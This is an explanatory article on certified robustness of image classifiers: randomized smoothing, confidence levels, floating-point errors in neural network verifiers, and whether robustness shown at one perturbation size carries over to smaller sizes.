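At t = 0.5, inside the certified radius of 0.565, the base classifier returns the other label, so the radius doesn't hold for it. The smoothed classifier keeps its label there because most noisy copies of 0.5 land outside the narrow interval. Its label never changes anywhere on the line, so the radius is valid for it but far smaller than it could be.

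The actual share is lower at 0.5 than at 1, so only the bound is sure to fall with distance.

Less noise makes the smoothed classifier behave more like the base classifier. With σ below about 0.2, its prediction also flips at t = 0.5. The certified radius then drops to about 0.37, so the certificate no longer covers t = 0.5.

If a company certifies the smoothed classifier but runs the base classifier to save time, the certificate doesn't apply to the predictions its users see. A similar problem can arise when a faster model replaces the vote. *RRISE* (2026) uses a surrogate, a model that predicts the smoothed classifier's answer without taking the vote. When the estimated probability of the top class is high enough to give a positive radius, the surrogate's label for x matches the smoothed classifier's with high probability, and the smoothed classifier keeps that label throughout the certified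 ball. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the surrogate keeps it too, so a system that receives an altered image has to check again that the estimated probability is high enough for that image.

### What the confidence level covers

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that nobody can compute the smoothed version of a neural network directly, so the certified radius has to come from an estimate with a controlled risk of error. If that risk is at most α = 0.001 per image, the expected number of invalid certificates among 10,000 test images is at most 10.

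The claims for all radii up to R are true if A's true share is at least p. This one condition holds with probability at least 1 − α, so the claims are all true together with at least that probability, and smaller radii don't need a further allowance for error.

An overestimate of p is also less likely to invalidate the guarantee at smaller radii. Suppose the program outputs p = 0.99 when the true share is 0.985. That share supports a radius of only 1.09, so the certificate at 1.16 is unjustified, but the label is still guaranteed not to change within a radius of 1.0.

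The confidence level applies to a single run of the procedure. If someone runs it ten times and keeps the largest radius, the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is too high can reach 1 per cent, and this selection favours a bound that is too high.

The sample size also limits the radius. If all n votes go to A, the lower bound is p = α^(1/n). At σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote gives a radius of about 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.91 with 100,000. Even a classifier that gives every input the same label can't be certified at a larger radius.

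A better confidence interval can recover a little of this loss. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that the usual Clopper–Pearson interval, which Cohen and colleagues use for step 3, is conservative, and proposes an optimal randomized version.

### Abstaining at a smaller perturbation

A running system has to estimate the vote again for every image, usually with far fewer noisy copies than were used for certification. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure tests whether the top class's lead over the runner-up is statistically significant at level α. It returns the top class if so and abstains otherwise. The probability that it returns a class different from the ideal smoothed classifier's answer is at most α.

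So an altered image can lie inside the certified ball and still get no answer, or occasionally a wrong one. An attacker can make abstention likely by finding a perturbation just inside the radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The following rates are the highest possible for an image where A starts with a share of 0.99, assuming two classes, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

| Distance | Lowest share for A | Abstention, 100 votes | 1,000 votes | 10,000 votes |
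|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 78% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 99% | 56% | under 0.1% |

The worst case improves as the perturbation shrinks, but the actual abstention rate can rise. With 20 votes per input, the smoothed one-input network abstains about 82 per cent of the time at t = 0.5 and 49 per cent at t = 1.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which A keeps a clear lead instead of a bare majority. The bound already gives such a radius, because A's share stays at or above a chosen level s at distances up to σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(s)). For s = 0.8 the radius is 0.74, compared with 1.16 for a bare majority. Within 0.74, a vote with 100 copies ends in abstention less than once in 500 queries.

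Abstention is less common on ordinary images. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstained on 12 per cent of images when it used 100 votes per image, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000.

How to score an abstention depends on what the experiment measures. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to limit what a model's answers reveal about its inputs, counts abstentions when it reports certified radii, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. In its attack experiments, the model must always return a label. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the model abstained, which would make the defence look more effective than it is.

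### Certifying the image that arrives

A deployed system usually sees only the image it receives, which someone may already have altered. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard way to use a certificate in such a system. The system tries to certify the received image at radius r and abstains if it can't. If the certificate holds and the original image is within r of the received one, the classifier gives both images the same label.

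If the original image has a radius of 1.16 and an attacker moves it by 0.5, the perturbed image still has a radius of at least 0.66 by the triangle inequality, before accounting for sampling error.

Certifying every image this way takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues' standard setup uses 50 votes to choose the label and 1,950 for the certificate. They replace the 1,950 with one run of a test that needs less computation, calibrated on a sample of unlabelled images. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70 per cent of images, and 56 per cent passed their test.

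The faster test has a weaker guarantee. It approves an image with a flipped label at most 5 per cent of the time on average over future inputs, but this limit may not hold for any particular image. The guarantee still covers smaller perturbations, because it averages over inputs and noise but holds for any point the attacker chooses in the ball around each input.

### When the noise depends on the input

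Cohen and colleagues use the same σ for every input. But an image far from the decision boundary can tolerate more noise than one close to it, so many researchers have tried to choose σ separately for each image. Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing Using Quasiconcave Optimization*, search for the σ that gives each image the largest radius. For a CIFAR-10 model trained with σ = 0.25, this raised the average certified radius from 0.429 to 0.509.

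The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) is valid if the classifier uses the same σ for every input in the ball. If the system chooses σ separately for each image, an altered image may get a different σ, and the proof no longer applies.

This can fail for the one-input network. At t = 0 with σ = 0.5, the formula gives a radius of 0.565. If the rule for choosing σ assigns 0.05 at t = 0.5, then 99 per cent of the noisy copies there fall in the interval with the other label, so the prediction flips at a distance of 0.5, inside that radius.

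With images, even a 5 per cent change in σ can flip the prediction. The noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about σ√3072, and this length varies very little from one copy to the next. It is nearly always close to 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 26.3 at σ = 0.475. Suppose a base classifier answers B within distance 26.6 of x and A everywhere else. At x with σ = 0.5, A gets 99.9 per cent of the votes, and the formula gives a radius above 1.5. But if the rule assigns σ = 0.475 to an image right next to x, B gets about 79 per cent of the votes there, so an almost invisible perturbation flips the prediction.

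In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) worked out the general case. Let σ₀ be the noise level at x and σ₁ the level at the altered image. When the two differ, the worst base classifier has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one. It predicts B inside the sphere if σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, and outside it if σ₁ is larger.

They then proved that the permitted difference between σ₀ and σ₁ shrinks as the number of pixel values grows. The table gives their lower limits for σ₁/σ₀. If the ratio is below the limit, the vote share at x can't certify the altered image, however close the two images are.

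| Data | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

With constant σ = 0.5 and p = 0.999, a CIFAR-10 image has a certified radius of about 1.55. If σ varies with the input, certifying even a radius of 1 requires that σ fall no more than 4.7 per cent below its value at x anywhere within that radius. In practice σ must stay even closer to its value at x, because the limits in the table do not account for the distance between the images.

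Súkeník and colleagues also derived a valid radius for noise that changes slowly enough. They require |log σ(x) − log σ(y)| ≤ c‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so σ at distance R lies between σ₀e^(−cR) and σ₀e^(cR). The program certifies R if A keeps its majority under the worst base classifier at each extreme. Both checks get harder to pass as R grows, so this certificate also covers all smaller radii.

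In the experiments, c was only 0.01 or 0.02, so σ could change by about 1 or 2 per cent per unit of distance. The method did better than constant noise at typical noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25 but was generally worse at 0.5. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet.

They also concluded that several earlier methods that optimised σ for each test image had no valid guarantee. One research team later acknowledged the problem and changed its method.

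### Can the noise vary safely?

*AdaptDel* (2025) notes that Gaussian noise can vary between inputs without needing a new certificate if its level depends only on the number of input values. Changing pixel values doesn't change how many there are, so the original and altered images get the same σ. *AdaptDel* smooths text by randomly deleting words or other tokens at a rate that adapts to the input. An attacker who inserts or removes a token changes the text's length, so the ordinary argument doesn't apply.

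*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) keeps the proof valid by choosing the noise from the clean image and using the same noise for every altered version of it. The certificate is therefore sound for a classifier built around that one clean image. But a deployed system that receives an altered image doesn't have the clean one, so it can't reproduce the noise level. If it picks the noise from the image it receives instead, the certificate doesn't cover it.

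*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) offers a better solution for deployment. It uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ from a few fixed values. Because this classifier is smoothed, it has its own certified radius, within which the choice of σ stays the same. If the choice is certified to radius 0.8 and the label to radius 1.16, the whole system is certified to 0.8, the smaller of the two.

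Within that smaller radius, the system is identical to an ordinary smoothed classifier with constant noise, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every smaller perturbation. The limits that Súkeník and colleagues proved don't prevent this, because σ is constant inside the certified ball and may jump by any amount outside it.

If the two certificates have error probabilities α and β, the combined certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α − β. Sun and colleagues split the usual error probability equally between the two, which they find reduces the certified radius very little. The extra classifier adds about 60 per cent to the computation for each prediction. In use, the system still estimates both votes from samples, so it can pick the wrong σ, abstain or return the wrong label at a perturbation smaller than the certified radius.

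## Can a prediction still flip inside a certified radius?

A prediction can flip inside a certified radius if the certificate is wrong. The subset proof shows that robustness at one radius implies robustness at every smaller radius, so it relies on the certificate being correct. If a verifier wrongly certifies radius 0.1, the proof does not establish robustness at 0.09 or 0.05, although the prediction may still be robust there.

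The seriousness of a false certificate depends on where the prediction flips. If the claimed radius is 0.1 and the flip is at 0.0999999, a slightly smaller radius could still be valid, but a flip at 0.02 rules out any radius above 0.02. Researchers have found failures of both kinds.

### Why two computers can disagree

Most certificates rest on proofs about real numbers, but networks and many verifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. The common 64-bit format can store every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion), but only the even ones just above it. A computer that adds 1 to 2⁵³ has to round the result and gets 2⁵³ again. The order of addition therefore matters, as Szász and colleagues point out:

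(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

A neural network adds up long lists of products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images it handles at once. On some systems the order changes from run to run.

The following one-input example shows what this can do to a certificate. Let x be at t = 0, and let the margin be

m(t) = 2 + t − (2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³).

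In exact arithmetic the bracket equals 1, so the margin is 1 + t and the prediction flips below t = −1. A computer that evaluates the bracket from left to right gets 0, so its margin is 2 + t and its prediction flips below t = −2. A verifier that adds in the same order certifies radius 1.9, which is correct for that computer. But a computer that cancels the two large numbers first gets 1, so its prediction has already flipped at t = −1.5. For this second computer, the certificate at 1.9 and the claim it implies at 1.6 are both false, although the claim at 0.9 happens to be true.

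The subset proof holds for any function, including the rounded one a computer runs, so rounding doesn't affect the proof. But rounding can invalidate the certificate the proof starts from. If the outputs vary between runs, the certificate has to cover every output the system can produce.

### Flips at the edge of the computed radius

Jin and colleagues searched for flips in the gap between the true radius and the computed one. For a linear two-class classifier with score w·x + b, the exact radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. Each step of this calculation can round up or down, so the result can be slightly too large. They moved the input straight towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values to find one that flips the label without exceeding that radius.

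A computer also rounds when it measures the distance to the altered input, so they used two standards for counting a flip. The lenient standard accepts a flip if the ordinary computed distance is within the radius. The strict standard accepts it only if a guaranteed upper bound on the distance is within the radius.

| Classifier | Certificate | Standard | Flips within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
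| Random linear classifiers | exact formula | lenient | about 50% |
| Random linear classifiers | exact formula | strict | about 5% |
| 45 linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | exact formula | lenient | up to 23.2% |
| 45 linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | exact formula | strict | up to 0.16% |
| Small network for digits 0 and 1 | β-CROWN | lenient | 2.6% (53 of 2,078) |
| Ten-digit network | mixed-integer solver | lenient | 15.8% (1,531 of 9,671) |
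| Ten-digit network with every ReLU active | mixed-integer solver | lenient | 60.8% (5,108 of 8,406) |

The 50 per cent figure arises because rounding inflates the radius about half the time. The strict figures are much lower, so exact distance measurements may place many of the lenient flips just outside the ball. All the neural network results use the lenient standard.

For the networks, Jin and colleagues found a flip first. They moved each image in steps of 0.00001 until its predicted label changed, then ran the verifier on a ball of exactly that radius. A sound verifier would not certify this ball, because it contains the flipped image. This test finds failures only at the edge of the ball. For one linear classifier, the computed radius for one digit was 333.6087764918925, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 255, and the label flipped just inside it, at a computed distance of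 333.6087764918924.

They also attacked randomized smoothing, with success rates of up to 21 per cent. These rates reflect sampling error as well as rounding. At the noise level with the highest rate, using 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100 cut the success rate from 21 to 5 per cent.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial optimisation program. They darkened 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, with the smallest margin in the ball barely above zero. They then changed the pixels of the verifier's worst-case image by tiny random amounts, without leaving the ball, until rounding pushed the margin below zero.

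They repeated this for five ways of computing the same network, for a total of 320 cases, and found flips in 82. A fast method that rounds less accurately accounted for 32 of those 82. Many searches failed because the verifier timed out before finding an image close enough to the limit, so the true number of vulnerable cases may be higher.

These flips are probably edge cases too. The smallest margin in the ball was almost zero, so the critical radius was probably very close to the certified one. Jin and colleagues consider their own attack stronger because it works on unaltered test images.

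A loose verifier can be safer here by accident. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, because its lower bound became negative well before the true margin did. But this protection isn't reliable. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN falsely certified, and they found flips under all five ways of computing the network's output.

### Is a slightly smaller radius enough?

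Claiming a slightly smaller radius than the computed one would exclude most of the flips described so far, but it wouldn't prove that the prediction can't flip within the smaller radius.

Jin and colleagues argue that no fixed reduction in the radius is safe. They describe a linear classifier with inputs of 3.3 billion, for which rounding errors in the radius reach about 1,000. That error is small relative to the radius, which is above 10¹⁶, so reducing the radius by 0.1 per cent would more than cover it. But no fixed percentage is safe either when large numbers cancel, as in the one-input example, where the computed radius is twice the exact one.

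Jia and Rinard also warn that verifying radius 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 does not guarantee robustness at the smaller radius. The verifiers don't bound their numerical errors, and the network's designer can enlarge those errors by rescaling its scores. Claiming a slightly smaller radius is a sensible precaution for a network trained in good faith, but it offers little protection when the network comes from someone untrusted.

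### Networks that behave differently when deployed

Szász and colleagues showed that changing the computer can flip a network's predictions however small the perturbation is. They added small components to an MNIST network that respond to the order of addition or the number of digits the computer keeps. The network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly on some systems, but on others the components switched it to wrong labels and its accuracy was 0.11 per cent. Changing only the number of images processed at once could also cause this switch. On one graphics processor, a version of the network had 0.11 per cent accuracy with one image at a time and 98.11 per cent with ten.

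Here the label is already wrong for the unaltered image, so reducing the radius, even to zero, doesn't help.

They then tested ten verifier configurations on four of these networks, using 100 images for each. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images.

| What triggers the wrong labels | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Number of digits kept | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 of 10 |
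| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

The hardest version didn't produce wrong labels on any of the eight systems tested, so that row concerns orders that are possible but nobody observed. The results also give little information about how often this happens by accident, since an attacker has to design such a network deliberately. But they show that a network can fail almost completely on a real computer even when the proof about the exact network is valid.

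An earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues exploits numerical errors inside the verifier's solver. In a comparison by Szász and colleagues, it fooled three of the eight configurations that gave a result, and all three use numerical optimisation. The attack can hide arbitrary behaviour in the network, so the flips can lie deep inside the ball.

### Finding bugs in verifiers

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes, which are hard to notice on problems where nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 VNN-COMP contest. The verifier Marabou reported every problem in a set built on vision transformers, a type of image network, as proved, and no other entrant found a counterexample. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

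Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark of small networks with known flips. They trained each network to give a wrong label at chosen points and the right label at the points an attack searched. They kept a planted flip only if strong attacks, including projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, found no flip in the ball. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks.

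Across five of the networks, three verifiers falsely certified balls that contain hidden counterexamples. Two of these networks used average pooling, which replaces each patch of values with its average. On one of the two, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT each falsely certified all nine test balls in one configuration. In another configuration, αβ-CROWN falsely certified six and NeuralSAT three. The other network had only one test ball, which both verifiers falsely certified in both configurations. Marabou's 2023 version falsely certified 29 of 30 balls across the remaining three networks. The verifier PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version falsely certified no balls, but neither supported the vision transformers.

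Zhou and colleagues traced the pooling error to a software library that αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. The library computed bounds as if each patch started exactly where the previous one ended. That wasn't true of these networks, so the bounds were for the wrong function. The developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

In every planted flip, each input value changes by at least 98 per cent of the radius. A radius 3 per cent smaller would exclude all of these flips, but it wouldn't remove the bug. Bounds for the wrong function can be wrong at any radius, and the benchmark doesn't plant flips closer to the original input.

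Contest organisers also have to decide what counts as a flip. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so the organisers scored the contest twice. With no tolerance for rounding, they counted 62 results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. With a tolerance of one millionth, the count rose to 495, because they accepted more counterexamples that contradicted other entrants' proofs. One tool, SobolBox, accounted for 382 of the 433 additional errors.

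*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one verifier can prove the original property while another "refutes" the relaxed one. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the entrant keeps its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a competitor's proof.

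In the main part of that contest, αβ-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and had one result that was incorrect or lacked a counterexample. NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and had 94 such results. These counts combine false proofs with missing counterexamples, so they don't show how often a certificate was false.

### Rounding outwards

Jin and colleagues propose replacing each number in the radius calculation with an interval that contains its true value. After every operation, the program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. For example, 1/3 becomes the interval between the nearest floating-point numbers below and above it. The final interval therefore contains the true radius, and the program reports its lower end.

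With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded under either standard. They prove that the method works for any certificate made of operations that have sound interval versions, but they tested it only on linear classifiers. The method adds computation to every operation, and the intervals can widen over a long calculation, which reduces the certified radius.

Jia and Rinard consider outward rounding more practical than exact arithmetic. Exact arithmetic would avoid the widening, but they expect it to be too slow for complete verifiers. It would also certify only networks that run in exact arithmetic, and they found no deep learning library that supports it.

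Outward rounding keeps the proof valid for the exact network, but a deployed network can still give a different result. For example, evaluating 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ from left to right involves no rounding, so the interval is [2, 2]. A computer that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones separately rounds both of them away and gets 0, which is outside the interval.

### Certifying the deployed arithmetic

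To close this gap, the verifier has to use the same order of addition, precision and rounding as the deployed computer. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds on a sum then contain the computed result. The deployed system must always add in the same order, which may rule out some fast parallel methods. Changing the processor, the software library or the number of images per batch can require certifying the network again.

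A verifier could instead try to cover every possible order of addition, but it would have to find the order with the worst result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard, and they prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always work.

Another option is to design the network so that rounding can't change its results. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the values passed between layers to multiples of one fixed step and the weights to multiples of another. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. If this combined step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer on any computer. The drawback is that the network must use coarser numbers, and researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

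### Checking proofs independently

A verifier can also write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. This could catch a false bound or a solver error if the checker interprets the network correctly. It wouldn't catch a difference between the exact network and the deployed one unless the proof covers the deployed arithmetic.

The verifier has to record its reasoning for every subproblem, so a long search can produce a very large proof. Zhou and colleagues also note that each existing proof-producing system works only with a particular verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. For now, entrants have to provide evidence when they claim a flip but not when they claim a certificate.

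## What does a safety test at one size show about smaller sizes?

A safety test shows how a system handled the inputs that somebody tried. A classifier that passes the severest test can still fail a milder one. For example, the one-input network with a bump keeps its label under a change of size 1 but flips under a change of 0.5. People often assume that a system that passes the severest test will also pass milder ones. This is the monotonicity assumption, and it is sensible for many machines. The stress in a bridge rises with the load, so a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 10, but no such law applies to a classifier.

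Unlike a certificate, which covers every input in the smaller ball, a test covers only a finite list of inputs, and the smaller ball may contain none of them. We therefore need evidence to determine whether the system would pass a milder test, and how much the severe test provides depends on how the testers chose its inputs.

### Random samples are nearly all full-size

The simplest test draws random perturbations evenly from the whole ball of radius ε and counts how many flip the prediction. When the model has many inputs, almost all of these perturbations have sizes close to ε, so the test hardly checks smaller ones. This is because shrinking a ball to 90 per cent of its radius multiplies its volume by 0.9ⁿ in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ alike, where n is the number of inputs.

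| Number of inputs n | Share of samples within 90% of the radius | Size that half the samples exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 0.71ε |
| 10 | 35% | 0.93ε |
| 784 (MNIST) | about 10⁻³⁶ | 0.999ε |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ | 0.9998ε |

The reason is easiest to see in ℓ∞, where a sample has size at most 0.9ε only if every single pixel change is that small. Each pixel meets this condition with probability 0.9, but 784 of them almost never do so together. Among a million samples for an MNIST digit, the smallest perturbation typically has about 98 per cent of the full size. (These samples are not severe in every respect, since the average pixel moves by only ε/2.)

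Suppose a classifier fails on half of the inputs within 0.09 of x and nowhere else. A random test at radius 0.09 finds a failure on about every second try. At radius 0.1, the same failures fill less than 10⁻³⁶ of the ball, so random testing only at that radius would find none with any feasible number of samples, and the classifier would get a perfect score.

The failing volume can't shrink as the ball grows, but the failing share can. Let p(r) be the share of the ball of radius r on which the classifier fails. For a smaller radius r and a larger radius R,

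p(r) ≤ p(R) · (R/r)ⁿ.

With 784 inputs and a failing share of one in a thousand at R, the right-hand side of the inequality is above 1 for every r below 99.1 per cent of R, so the inequality provides no information at those sizes.

If the failing share is exactly zero at one size, it is also zero at every smaller size. When the scores are continuous, a share of zero means that no perturbation in the ball flips the prediction, because an input with a margin below zero would have neighbours in the ball with margins below zero, and together they would fill some volume. But sampling can't establish that the share is exactly zero. If 10,000 samples produce no failures, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the share is below about 0.03 per cent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point about rare failures: a million random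 tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion.

### Estimating very small failure probabilities

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measure robustness by the probability that a random input violates the required property. For image classifiers, they draw the input uniformly from the ball of radius ε, so this probability is p(ε), the share of the ball that fails. They argue that this measure is more informative than a yes-or-no answer when a network has some failures, as most networks do.

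Adaptive multi-level splitting is a method for estimating tiny probabilities. The program starts with, say, 10,000 random perturbations and keeps the tenth with the lowest margins. It copies these until it has 10,000 again, then moves each copy by many small random steps that never take its margin above the highest margin among those kept. It then repeats the process, and each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 40 per cent of the samples flip the prediction after six rounds, the estimated probability of a flip is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million.

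They compared splitting with plain sampling on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already found that 172 of 500 properties have counterexamples. Plain sampling used 10 billion samples per property and missed the counterexamples for 8 of the 172. Splitting found counterexamples for all 172, and a typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. The network has only six inputs, so more than half of a ball's volume would lie within 90 per cent of its radius. Plain sampling missed these failures because they were rare, even without the added difficulty of volume concentrating near the ball's surface.

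Webb and colleagues estimate the probability of failure separately at each radius ε. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the estimate fell smoothly as ε decreased. This is some evidence that the share of perturbations that cause failure usually shrinks with the radius in ordinary trained networks, but it comes from ten test images and doesn't guarantee the same result for another image.

In another experiment, they trained an MNIST network to be robust at radii that rose from 0.01 to 0.1, then measured its robustness at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Training improved robustness at 0.2, but robustness at 0.3 began to fall after about 20 epochs. Even for the same network, robustness at one radius was therefore a poor predictor of robustness at another.

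If the program finds no failure, it has to stop somewhere, so it treats any probability below a chosen floor as zero. In the training experiment the floor was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. If the true share at R is below that, the inequality above limits the share at 0.75R to about 2 in 100 billion, but gives no limit at 0.7R. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures when an adversary is looking for them, because the nearest counterexample can lie in a region too small to affect the estimate.

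Boetius and colleagues compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on such probabilities, using the same splitting and bounding techniques as ordinary verifiers. On a set of aircraft collision avoidance problems, their program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier method that also gives guaranteed bounds. These bounds have no sampling error, but a proven bound of one in a million at one radius still carries over to smaller radii only through the inequality.

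### Searching for one radius where failures begin

In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) call the share of inputs that fail the adversarial density. Their tool, PROVERO, tests whether the density is below a threshold instead of estimating it, which takes far fewer samples when the density is far from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.001 and 99 per cent confidence, direct estimation needs over 55 million samples, while PROVERO needs 4,246 if the true density is 0.3.

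They then define the adversarial hardness of an image as the largest radius at which PROVERO reports a density below one in a thousand. This definition assumes that the density crosses the threshold only once, so the reported density should be below the threshold at smaller radii and above it at larger ones. In the example with failures in half of the inner ball, the density is 50 per cent at radius 0.09 and practically zero at 0.1, so a search that starts at 0.1 and moves upwards misses the failures.

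In practice, hardness correlated fairly well with the smallest radius at which projected gradient descent succeeded. The correlation averaged 0.86 over 38 networks and ranged from 0.58 to 0.98 for individual networks. Images with a large hardness therefore tend to need large attack perturbations too, but the two radii need not be equal. Baluta and colleagues warn that hardness is not the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Adversarial examples already exist at any radius where their true density reaches one in a thousand, so the critical radius may be much smaller than the hardness.

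PROVERO was also tested on 33 MNIST networks at 11 ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.25, each separately. It gave a definite answer in more than 95 per cent of these tests, whereas ERAN, a sound but incomplete verifier, was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs at radii above 0.05. PROVERO can answer more often because its test is easier to settle. A "yes" allows some failures in the ball, and these may fill a larger share of a smaller ball.

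### Attack success at different budgets

An attack looks for failures deliberately, so it has a much better chance than random sampling of finding rare ones. But an attack that only tries full-size steps says little about smaller sizes. For the one-input network, compare a single step of length ε to the right with a search of the whole ball:

| Budget ε | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
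| One step of length ε | no flip | flip | no flip | no flip |
| Search of the whole ball | no flip | flip | flip | flip |

The budget is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the best possible attack can't become less successful as the budget grows. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) lists checking this among the basic sanity tests for an evaluation. If measured success falls as the budget increases, the attack is probably flawed. In the table, the single step succeeds at 0.5 but not at 0.7, so it fails the test. Networks that have gone through catastrophic overfitting can fail it in the same way.

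The same test can miss the problem if the budgets are badly chosen. The single step, tried only at 0.3, 0.7 and 1, would succeed at none of them, so its success rate would show no fall. A weak attack can also pass. If an attack breaks 10, 20 and 30 of 100 images at three increasing budgets, while 40, 70 and 95 are actually vulnerable, its success rate rises as it should, but it misses most of the vulnerable images.

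Two papers that propose defences report this kind of test. One is *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), where raising the perturbation budget from 4 to 8 lowered accuracy under attack by more than 25 per cent, and a budget of 16 defeated the network completely. At a fixed budget, increasing the number of attack steps from 5 to 200 lowered accuracy from 48.7 to 42.3 per cent. Accuracy changed little after 50 steps, so the attack had probably converged.

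*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) reports that the loss on fast gradient sign examples rises steadily with perturbation size. This tests intermediate sizes along the single-step direction, where a distorted interval would lie. But the average loss could rise steadily even if the loss on a few images peaked at a smaller size.

A tester can remove drops in the attack success curve by counting an image as broken at every budget at or above the smallest one that broke it. This correction is valid, but the corrected curve never falls, so the tester has to check the raw results for drops first.

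The survey also describes a random search that starts at large distances from the image and moves to smaller ones only after it finds an adversarial example. This works well for finding a small perturbation when large ones also succeed. But if the adversarial examples lie in an enclosed region near the image, the search may find none at large distances and never move inwards. The method therefore relies on the monotonicity assumption.

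Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works, without a fixed budget. Carlini and colleagues mention the average or median size of this perturbation as a common alternative to the worst loss within one budget. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports such attacks. In ℓ1 and ℓ0, they succeeded on nearly 100 per cent of images for every model tested, with perturbations up to one or two orders of magnitude smaller than earlier attacks needed. Each success gives an upper limit on the critical radius, but a smaller perturbation might also work.

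### Rotations, shifts and graded corruptions

Tests with rotated, shifted or blurred images usually have a severity setting, such as an angle or a level from 1 to 5. Each setting produces a particular altered image, so these tests are closer to checking changes of exactly one size (the sphere reading) than all changes up to that size (the ball reading).

For rotations, errors can't rise steadily over the whole range, because a full turn restores the original image. A quarter turn leaves a plus sign unchanged, but an eighth of a turn makes it look like a multiplication sign. An eighth of a turn also blurs the image slightly because it blends neighbouring pixel values, whereas a quarter turn on a square grid only moves them to new places.

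A small example shows how shifts can behave the same way. Many image networks shrink their internal grids by keeping every second value. Suppose a network reads a row of eight pixels, keeps those in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, and answers "dot" if any of them is bright:

| Shift to the right | Position of the bright pixel | Does the network keep it? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | yes | dot |
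| 1 | 4 | no | no dot |
| 2 | 5 | yes | dot |

The network passes the test with a two-pixel shift but fails it with a one-pixel shift. Real networks combine many overlapping measurements, so the effect would normally be much weaker, but the shift itself doesn't rule it out.

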